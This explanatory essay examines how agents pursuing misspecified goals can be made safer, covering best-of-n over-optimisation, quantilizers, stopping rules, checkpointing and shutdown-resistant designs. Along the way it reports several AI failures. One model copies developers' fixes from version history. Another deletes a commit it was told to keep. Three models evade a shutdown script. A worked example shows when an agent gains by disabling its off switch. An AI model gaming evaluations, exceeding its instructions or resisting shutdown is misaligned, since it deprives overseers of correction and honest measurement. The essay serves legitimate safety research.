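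Spreading attempts is useful when an agent suspects that the target is off by a certain amount but doesn't know in which direction, or whether it is off at all. If the agent knew the direction, it would move its aim instead. Suppose the stated target is equally likely to be right or one unit off. Ten careful attempts, with a spread of 0.2, succeed half the time, and ten wide ones, with a spread of 1, succeed 73 per cent of the time. Two careful attempts followed by eight wide ones succeed 77 per cent of the time.

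Random variation can make up for a goal that is wrong in one or two respects, but hardly for one that is wrong in many. If the intended target lies one unit from the specified goal in an unknown direction in three dimensions, the best spread gives each attempt a 0.0025 chance of landing within 0.2 of the target, and the agent would need about 280 attempts for an even chance of landing that close at least once. In ten dimensions, the chance per attempt is about two in a hundred million.

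The calculation also assumes that misses are harmless. With a spread of 1, the agent makes more than nine misses for every hit, so the attempts aren't worth making if a miss loses more than about 11 per cent of what a hit gains.

The other assumption is that somebody recognises a hit. An agent that judges its ten attempts by the stated target will submit the one closest to that target, which has a less than one in 5,000 chance of being a hit. The variety is useful only if a person who knows what they wanted reviews the attempts, or if the agent tests them against something other than the stated goal.

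### When repetition hurts

Let ε be the chance that one attempt produces an unwanted result, such as a program that passes its tests by switching them off. The chance that n attempts produce at least one such result is at most nε, the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the attempts are independent. If unwanted results always occurred together, the chance would stay at ε however many attempts the agent made. Shared errors, which made repetition less useful earlier, therefore also make it less dangerous.

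Best-of-n selection means making n attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. When developers use it with language models, the model writes n answers, and a reward model, a second program trained to predict how people would rate an answer, scores them. The chosen answer can be unwanted only if at least one of the n is, so the probability of choosing an unwanted answer has the same bound, nε. That probability comes close to the bound whenever unwanted answers score well.

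Suppose the true value of ordinary attempts averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the score measures it perfectly. Suppose also that one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores higher than any ordinary attempt even though its true value is −20.

| Attempts | Chance that the chosen one exploits the flaw | Average true value of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
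| 10 | 0.010 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | −11.45 |

In the table, the chosen attempt's score keeps rising as the number of attempts grows, but its true value peaks at about 20 attempts and then falls sharply. This is called over-optimisation. An agent that watched only the score would see no reason to stop. Stroebl and his colleagues found a similar peak when they used weak tests to check programs.

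### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the highest score leads to disappointment even when no attempt exploits a flaw. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent that estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. This is true even if each estimate is correct on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high.

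Suppose three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options it is about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes. The curse weakens when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives these figures for three options:

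| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1 because of an error in the simulation. The curse is considerably more persistent than that figure suggests.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent expected beforehand. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions,

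adjusted estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. The noisier the estimate, the further this pulls it back towards the average. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share the same prior, their order stays the same. The agent then makes the same choice as before and merely expects less from it.

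The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the essay describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents on the lid. One estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine can be off by up to 19 either way, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins. An agent that expected boxes to hold 45 coins, give or take 5, would adjust the 60 down to about 49 and choose the box with 50.

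But if the agent had expected a spread of 8 coins instead of 5, it would have adjusted the 60 to about 52 and chosen wrongly. Other commenters ask where the prior comes from, and one of them suspects that the adjustment may only hide old mistakes. Finding a prior is a serious problem when the goal is misspecified, because the agent would need to know how far stated goals usually differ from intended ones, and it has no record of that.

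The curse is also only the mildest way a score can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. The optimiser's curse is the "regressional" form. In the causal form, raising the score doesn't raise the value it used to correlate with, as when a student memorises the answers to a test. In the extremal form, the score tracks value over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In the adversarial form, another agent manipulates the score. *Embedded Agency* argues that these forms tend to appear in that order as an agent searches harder. If so, a selection method that works with ten attempts may fail with ten thousand for reasons that were not apparent in the first ten.

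### When more effort serves the wrong target

The study of effort settings by Sun and colleagues includes an example of a misspecified goal in its software repair tasks. The stated goal was to make the project's tests pass, and the intended one was to work out the repair from the description and the code. But the project's version history, which the models could read, sometimes contained the repair its programmers had eventually made.

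GPT-5.6-sol read the programmers' repair on 15.9 per cent of the tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at very high effort. In one task, the model without extended reasoning solved the problem from the description for $0.19. At very high effort it did the same work, then found the programmers' repair in the history, replaced its own solution with it and confirmed that the two files were identical. This run passed the same tests but cost $1.00.

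Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent at very high effort and from 61.4 to 59.1 per cent at low effort, so extra effort no longer helped. Although the restrictions blocked its attempts, the model still tried to find answers online on 68.2 per cent of the tasks at very high effort and 9.1 per cent at low effort.

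The same comparison for all eight models shows how many percentage points each gained between its lowest reasoning setting and its highest:

| Model | Gain from effort, original tasks | Gain from effort, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | 47.7 | 29.5 |
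| Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.0 | 18.2 |

The average gain from extra effort fell from about 26 points to about 8 after the correction. With only 44 tasks, the figures for single models are rough, but the gain shrank for all eight. Extra effort still helped several models, so they weren't using it only to find answers. Copying the repair might please a user who just wants working software, but it is a failure for someone measuring a model's skill, who learns nothing from it.

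Extra work can also break a requirement that the model overlooks. In a software repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At its highest effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved version) that it was supposed to keep.

Training can have the same effect before an agent makes any attempt. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in one corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. It also shows that selecting training mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible route makes this less likely.

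### Quantilizers

If searching for the highest score makes a wrong goal dangerous, an agent could search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called quantilization. The agent starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the stated goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth.

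When q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser limited to actions a person might take. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. The top fraction q contains only a share q of the base distribution's probability, so the quantilizer scales up the probability of each action in it by 1/q, and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If hidden costs are never negative, the same factor limits the average cost:

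expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution ÷ q

According to MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If a person would cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, the 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 1,000.

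Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee does better on the stated goal. Picking the best of ten attempts also keeps expected harm to at most ten times that of a single attempt. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a random choice from the top tenth averages 1.75. The best of ten does worse because the ten attempts sometimes include none from the top tenth.

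Carey restates the guarantee in terms of true value. If the average hidden cost of people's own actions is at most k, a quantilizer's true value is on average at least its stated score minus k/q. For normally distributed scores and a k of 0.05, this gives:

| Fraction q | Average stated score | Largest average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
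| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The best fraction q here is about a tenth. The stated score rises slowly as q shrinks, but the possible hidden harm doubles each time q halves.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that actions may be much worse than the stated goal suggests, but never much better. Carey shows that in the opposite case, where hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee than anything in between. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, an online post on the same results, considers this last case the realistic one for a fully autonomous agent, whose actions may have far-reaching effects, both good and bad. It leaves the question open for more limited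 tasks.

The post explains why maximising a mixture of the stated goal and similarity to human behaviour gives no guarantee when there are very many possible actions. An agent that does this tends to settle on one action that people almost never take, and that action could cause unlimited hidden harm. A quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choice over many actions.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately wrong goals. In one of them, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its stated goal rewarded leaning forwards. In all three games, programs that maximised the stated goal scored highly on it but did badly at the intended task, and quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better in the hopping game, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. The abstract's claim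 that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. The theory gave a guarantee for only one of the games, a pinball game, and imitation did better there.

Part of the reason may be that the quantilizers learned from only a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, and the top 1 per cent of that is very little data. These experiments date from 2019 and used small programs, so they are weak evidence of how the rule would work with current models.

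MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent chooses each of three steps from the top tenth, a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as it would be for a person. To keep the factor at 10, the agent has to choose from the top tenth of whole plans instead. Quantilizers are also of little use for tasks that people could hardly ever do. If a person would find a solution once in a million tries, the agent needs a q of about one in a million, which allows expected cost to rise as much as a millionfold.

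Finally, people worry that any agent with a modest goal might build a maximiser to achieve it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do. The bound supports this, since a quantilizer can be at most 1/q times as likely to build one as under the base distribution. The same limit applies to seizing resources. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) nevertheless includes quantilizers among the decision rules it examines for a tendency to seek power. The protection depends on the base distribution, and a person with an AI system's abilities might not act the way ordinary people do.

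### Aiming for a set value

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a score, and a higher score is always better. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project whose agents instead aim for a set value, called an aspiration, and treat overshooting it as an error, just like falling short.

Asking for an exact average differs from asking for "at least" a certain amount. Suppose every attempt in the running example is scored and someone wants 1.5 successes an hour. An agent that must average at least 1.5 can make six quick attempts, which average 2.1 successes, and can look for ways to produce far more. If the average must be exactly 1.5, the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the quick plan and the careful one, which averages 0.9.

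In longer tasks, the agent must adjust its aspiration after each action. Before acting, it calculates the lowest and highest averages it could still reach afterwards, and how far up that range its aspiration lies. Once it sees the result, it aims for the same relative position in the new range. For example, an agent that may make up to six quick attempts, and may stop early, can average anything from 0 to 2.1 successes. Suppose it aims for 1.05. One attempt yields 0.35 successes on average, so making it changes the range to 0.35 to 2.1, and 1.05 lies 40 per cent of the way up. The remaining five attempts can add an average of 0 to 1.75, so the agent then aims for 40 per cent of 1.75, or 0.70. Adding the 0.35 expected from the first attempt gives 1.05 again.

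If the agent's model of the world is correct and its aspiration is within reach, the average result will match the aspiration exactly, but individual results may not. The agent in the example aims for another 0.70 successes whether its first attempt worked or not. In a more extreme case, an agent told to keep a greenhouse at an average of 20 degrees could let it freeze at 0 half the time and heat it to 40 the other half. The rule therefore needs further criteria that favour moderate actions and predictable results, and people can get those criteria wrong too.

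An aspiration doesn't correct a mistaken target either. An agent that aims for a set value of the wrong quantity still pursues the wrong thing, only less extremely. This helps if the harm comes from extremes, as in the best-of-n example, but not in the offset example, where the agent was already aiming for a set value and missed because that value was wrong.

### Stopping after a satisfactory result

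The simplest response is to set a standard, make attempts until one meets it, and then stop. In the running example, an agent that makes all six quick attempts produces an average of 6ε unwanted results. An agent that stops at its first success makes 2.6 attempts on average, so it produces an average of 2.6ε. Stopping also prevents it from choosing a later result that scores higher but is worse.

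Stopping at the first attempt that meets a standard is closely related to quantilization. If a tenth of all attempts meet the standard, the first one to do so is a random draw from the top tenth, which is exactly what a 0.1-quantilizer picks. Taylor's guarantee then applies, and the agent needs ten attempts on average. With a limit of ten attempts, however, it would find no attempt that meets the standard about 35 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-ten always returns one of its attempts.

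A comment on *When to use quantilization* applies the idea to teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers more for every extra point their pupils score, even good teachers have a reason to teach to the test. If it pays a fixed bonus above a pass mark, good teachers can expect to earn it through ordinary teaching, though weak ones may still teach to the test to reach the mark. A reply points out that this relies on good teachers caring about more than the bonus.

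The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to relying on limited goals because they can still lead to unlimited activity. An agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. If its goal is to make success as probable as possible, it always has something left to do, such as checking again, making a spare, or removing anything that might interfere.

With the imperfect check from an earlier section, a quick result that passed once was right with probability 0.84, and one that passed two independent checks was right with probability 0.98. Passing a third raises this to 0.998, and a fourth to 0.9998. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking again, it has no reason to stop after any particular check.

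The objection applies to agents that maximise the probability of success. One answer is to let the agent stop once its confidence reaches a set level, say 0.95, which here would take two checks. The agent can know that its calculated probability has reached that level, even though it can't be certain that it has succeeded. An aspiration-based agent avoids the problem similarly, because it aims for a certain average and gains nothing by pushing the probability of success higher. However, an agent that needs a confidence of 0.95 may be indifferent to how it gets there, and might choose a drastic method that reaches 0.9999 or change the check to make it easier to pass.

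Another way is to penalize the agent for each further step. If the penalty is 1 per cent of the value of success, the agent stops when no step would raise its chance of success by more than one percentage point. But the penalty covers only the resources that somebody thought to include. An agent penalized for time but not for electricity will finish quickly and waste power, so its goal is still misspecified.

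A fixed budget is cruder but harder to get wrong. In the running example, the work ends after 60 minutes, however uncertain the agent still is. This protects people only as long as the agent can't get itself more time.

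## When work may be interrupted

Until now, the agent has had its full hour unless it caused a disaster itself. Now suppose outside events, such as a power failure or a supervisor's order, can also stop the work. These interruptions come at random, once every 120 minutes on average, and the agent's actions don't affect how likely they are.

Let λ be the number of interruptions per minute, here 1/120. The chance of working for t minutes without one is e^(−λt). A careful attempt needs 60 clear minutes, which it gets with probability e^(−60/120) = 0.607. Its chance of success therefore falls from 0.90 to

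0.607 × 0.90 = 0.546

A quick attempt needs only 10 clear minutes. It gets them with probability 0.920, so its chance of success is 0.920 × 0.35 = 0.322. If an interruption ruins only the current attempt and the agent starts the next one on schedule, the chance of at least one success in six is

1 − (1 − 0.322)^6 = 0.903

If an interruption ends all work, the agent reaches the second attempt only when the first has failed without an interruption, which has probability 0.920 × 0.65 = 0.598. The chance of succeeding on the second attempt is then 0.322 × 0.598, on the third 0.322 × 0.598², and so on. The six chances add up to

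0.322 × (1 − 0.598^6)/(1 − 0.598) = 0.764

Even unlimited attempts would give only 0.80. (The calculation is the same as for disasters, but here the agent's own attempts don't cause the harm.)

On the curve fitted to the running example, other ways of dividing the hour give:

| Attempts in the hour | No interruptions | Interruption ruins the current attempt | Interruption ends all work |
|---|---|---|---|
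| 1 | 0.900 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.811 | 0.686 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.877 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.764 |
| 6 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.764 |
| 10 | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.700 |

The best number of attempts rises from four to five or six. The 0.546 in the third column understates the careful plan's chance of success, because an agent interrupted after 20 minutes could use the remaining 40 for a shorter attempt. That would raise the chance to about 0.78, still well below 0.90.

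Interruptions can also make quick attempts the better choice even when those attempts share an error. When the quick method had a fault on 15 per cent of tasks, the careful attempt had a 0.90 chance of success, compared with 0.815 for the quick attempts. If interruptions ruin only the current attempt, those chances fall to 0.55 and 0.80. The careful attempt remains the better choice only if interruptions come less often than about once every ten hours.

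### The expected time to finish

Without a deadline, the agent can start again after every interruption until it finishes. Suppose a task needs t minutes of continuous work and each interruption destroys all progress. A try gets through with probability e^(−λt), so the agent needs e^(λt) tries on average, and all but the last end in an interruption. The average number of interruptions is therefore e^(λt) − 1. Interruptions come at a rate of λ per minute, so their average number is also λ times the average total time. Setting the two equal gives

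average time to finish = (e^(λt) − 1)/λ

Pal and Reuveni's formula for restarts gives the same answer. In this case every run takes the same time, so a restart can only delay completion.

| Length of task | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.3 hours |
| 2 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 8 hours | 107 hours |

Interruptions barely delay a short task, but they stretch a task of one working day to more than four days of round-the-clock work. Ignoring start-up time, the expected delay for a short task is about λt²/2, where λ is the interruption rate and t is the task's length, so doubling the length quadruples the delay. For long tasks, the delay grows exponentially with length.

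### Saving progress

An agent that saves its work loses only what it has done since the last save. Eight hours of work could be split into 32 stretches of 15 minutes, with a save after each. If a save takes one minute, the job then takes 9.1 hours on average instead of 107.

Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes work. Computer engineers, who call a save a checkpoint, have used a simple formula for the best interval since Young published it in 1974. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) sets out the reasoning. Let C be the time one save takes and T the interval between saves. Saving uses up a share C/T of the agent's time. An interruption falls on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 minutes of work, so interruptions waste a further share λT/2. The total,

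C/T + λT/2

is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/λ)

With C = 1 and λ = 1/120, the best interval is √240, or about 15 minutes, and the agent wastes about 13 per cent of its time. If interruptions were four times as frequent, the best interval would only halve, because of the square root. The exact choice matters little, since an interval twice or half as long as the best one increases the waste by only a quarter.

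The formula is an approximation. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) points out that it holds only if the time between interruptions is long compared with the time a save takes, and that the rate of interruptions may be hard to estimate. The formula also leaves out the time needed to reload saved work. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, include this time and maximise the share of time a system is available. If reloading took five minutes in the example, their formula would give an interval of about 17 minutes, close enough to Young's to make no practical difference.

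A fault that the agent notices late is harder to deal with, because the agent may already have saved the damaged work. Saxena's group found that when detection is very slow, the interval between saves should be at least as long as the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds instead that the best interval doesn't depend on the delay. The two may differ in how many old saves they assume the agent keeps. An agent that keeps only its latest save has no sound save to return to if that one contains the fault.

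Saving also improves the careful attempt's chances when the hour is a strict limit. If the agent saves three times, resumes immediately after an interruption and hands in whatever it has finished by the end, its chance of success on the fitted curve is roughly 0.87, compared with 0.55 if it saves nothing. Quick attempts don't need saves, since each is shorter than the best interval between saves. When an interruption ends all of the agent's work, saving helps only if somebody else can carry on from the last save.

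### What an agent gains by preventing a stop

An agent that expects interruptions can hurry, split its work into shorter attempts, or save its progress along the way. None of these makes it harder for other people to stop it. The agent might also try to prevent the interruption. Buying a battery in case of a power failure would be harmless, but the agent could also disable the off switch to keep a supervisor from stopping it, which would make a mistake in its goal much harder to correct.

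An agent that hurries because it is short of time may skip a check or take an irreversible step before anyone can object. But its supervisor can still stop it, which is the most important thing if the agent's goal is misspecified.

How much an agent would gain by preventing interruptions depends on how it has organised its work:

| Plan | Chance of success with interruptions | Gain if there were none |
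|---|---|---|
| One careful attempt, nothing saved | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| One careful attempt, saved every 15 minutes | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Six quick attempts, interruption ruins the current one | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Six quick attempts, interruption ends all work | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Suppose that disabling the off switch takes ten minutes and almost always works. The chance that nobody stops the agent during those ten minutes is 0.920, and five quick attempts afterwards succeed with probability 0.884, so its overall chance of success is 0.920 × 0.884 = 0.81. If a stop ends all work, an agent that cares only about success disables the switch, because leaving it alone gives only a 0.76 chance. But leaving it alone gives a 0.90 chance if a stop ruins only the current attempt, so the same agent would then do that. People can therefore weaken the incentive to resist by letting agents save their work and resume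 it later, unless the stop is meant to end the work for good.

Some evidence suggests that unfinished work leads AI systems to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

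These models had a task to finish and little reason to think finishing it would do harm, so the result may show confusion about priorities more than a wish to survive. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. All this evidence also comes from 2025 models on one harmless task.

The calculation with the off switch also assumes that the agent learns nothing from a stop. That holds for a power failure, but a supervisor usually has a reason. Thorstad argues that an agent which cares about people's wishes would take a request to stop as evidence that continuing might have bad results. He compares it to his dog, which drops something it wants to eat when told to. This argument depends on the agent caring about what people want, and an agent with a misspecified goal may not. Some researchers have therefore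 looked for rules that would make even such an agent safe to stop.

### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from rewards. Its example is a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. Outdoor work then earns the robot only 0.5 on average, if we ignore walking time, so it learns to stay inside. The interruptions have taught it a different task from the one its owner wanted, which was to bring in boxes. A similar robot might learn to disable its off switch.

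Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. At each step, the agent follows

- an interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability θ × I;
- its own policy otherwise.

Here, I is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption. It could be 1 whenever someone has pressed the button. θ is the chance that the agent then obeys. θ starts below 1 because an agent that people always stop in the same place can never learn what lies beyond that point, and it rises towards 1 as the agent learns.

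An agent's own policy is safely interruptible if the agent, despite learning under interruptions, comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Formally, for every choice of I and of interruption policy, there must be some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong show that some standard learning methods are already safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action next, so an interruption that forces a worse action doesn't enter the estimate. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, including a forced one, so it learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. It becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

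Suppose such an agent faces the running example many times, and all interruptions come from the supervisor's button. It learns to compare the plans as if it always had the full hour, so it makes six quick attempts, which would have a 0.925 chance of success, against 0.90 for the careful attempt. It spends no time disabling the button, since it expects no one to press it. But if the quick method has the shared fault, its chance falls to 0.815, and the agent chooses the careful attempt, which succeeds only 55 per cent of the time because of interruptions. The agent also doesn't save its work, because a save takes a minute and is useful only after an interruption. The rule removes the incentive to prevent a stop by removing every reason to prepare for one, so it also discourages harmless preparations such as saving.

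Orseau and Armstrong argue that if people switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. They suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution from unscheduled ones. Power failures differ from both because they are part of the environment, so the agent can learn about them and protect its work.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and the button may fail often before then. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance that the agent ignores a press can be as high as 1/ln(t) after t steps, which is still 7 per cent after a million steps. They ask whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so they don't cover environments where mistakes can be irreversible.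 A further proof drops this assumption, but no computer could run the agent it describes.

It is also unclear whether the approach extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly and that developers often use to train language models. An agent that expects no more interruptions also has no reason to keep the button working. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) therefore treats the property as only one part of corrigibility, which means letting people correct the mistakes they made in building an agent.

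### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that can expect a shutdown and plan for it, but won't pay to change when it comes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. His rule, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

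1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Under POST, no improvement to a long life would make the agent always choose it over a short one.

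An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be of little use. But outside the simplest settings, an agent can't choose a length directly, because every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to make one more likely than another, just as someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream wheel equally won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. From this and POST he derives a condition called Neutrality, which says that the agent always chooses one option over another with the same possible lengths if it is at least as good for every length and better for some length.

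In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown, making one paperclip now and probably stopping there. Or it can give up that paperclip to resist shutdown, and probably survive to make two later. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 compared with 1.2. But if the agent stops early, it makes one paperclip by allowing shutdown and none by resisting, and if it stops late, it makes three by allowing and two by resisting. Allowing shutdown is better whether the agent stops early or late, so a neutral agent allows it.

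We can apply the same test to the off switch in the running example. Suppose again that a stop ends all work and that disabling the switch takes ten minutes. The agent compares its chances of success for each possible stopping time:

| Ten-minute periods before the stop | Starts work at once | Disables the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
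| 5 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Starting work is better in every row, so the neutral agent leaves the switch alone, even though disabling it would raise its overall chance of success from 0.76 to 0.81. This holds only if disabling the switch takes some time or effort, and the agent never thinks it has made a stop at any of these times impossible. If the easiest way to do the work happened to block the switch, Neutrality would not rule out that method.

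The neutral agent also prefers six quick attempts to the careful one, because the careful attempt is worthless if the stop comes before the hour is over and slightly worse if it doesn't. With the shared fault, the careful attempt is better for a full hour and worse for anything shorter, so Neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice. Thornley extends the condition to such cases by having the agent maximise expected utility as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at each moment. If the agent takes the interruption rate in the example as fixed, it compares 0.68 for the quick attempts with 0.55 for the careful one and chooses the former. So, unlike the safely interruptible agent, this agent can split its work because it expects a stop.

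Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying tax. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection in a footnote, saying that the tax argument fails because people prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't acting against its preferences.

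That reply defends the agent's consistency, but not its usefulness to someone who does want more work done. Thorstad describes a grid on which an agent collects coins and can press a button to gain three extra moves. An ordinary learning agent presses it, while an agent trained for neutrality presses it about half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. He calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that the case for accepting it is strong enough. In the running example, a neutral agent wouldn't spend one minute asking its supervisor for another hour, because for any given stopping time that minute is wasted.

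Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose a shortcut raises the accuracy of each quick attempt from 0.35 to 0.40 but breaks a safety rule, so the supervisor will almost certainly stop the agent after the first attempt. For any given stopping time, the shortcut gives a better chance of success, so the agent takes it, even though its overall chance of success falls from 0.76 to about 0.37. The supervisor can at least stop this agent and retrain it, which may not be possible with an agent that resists. But that helps little if the shortcut does lasting harm before the stop.

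To train for neutrality, researchers reduce an agent's reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained this way were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down, even on unfamiliar tasks. A neutral agent never does this, so the training brought the agents closer to neutrality but did not establish the full neutrality that Thornley's proof relies on.
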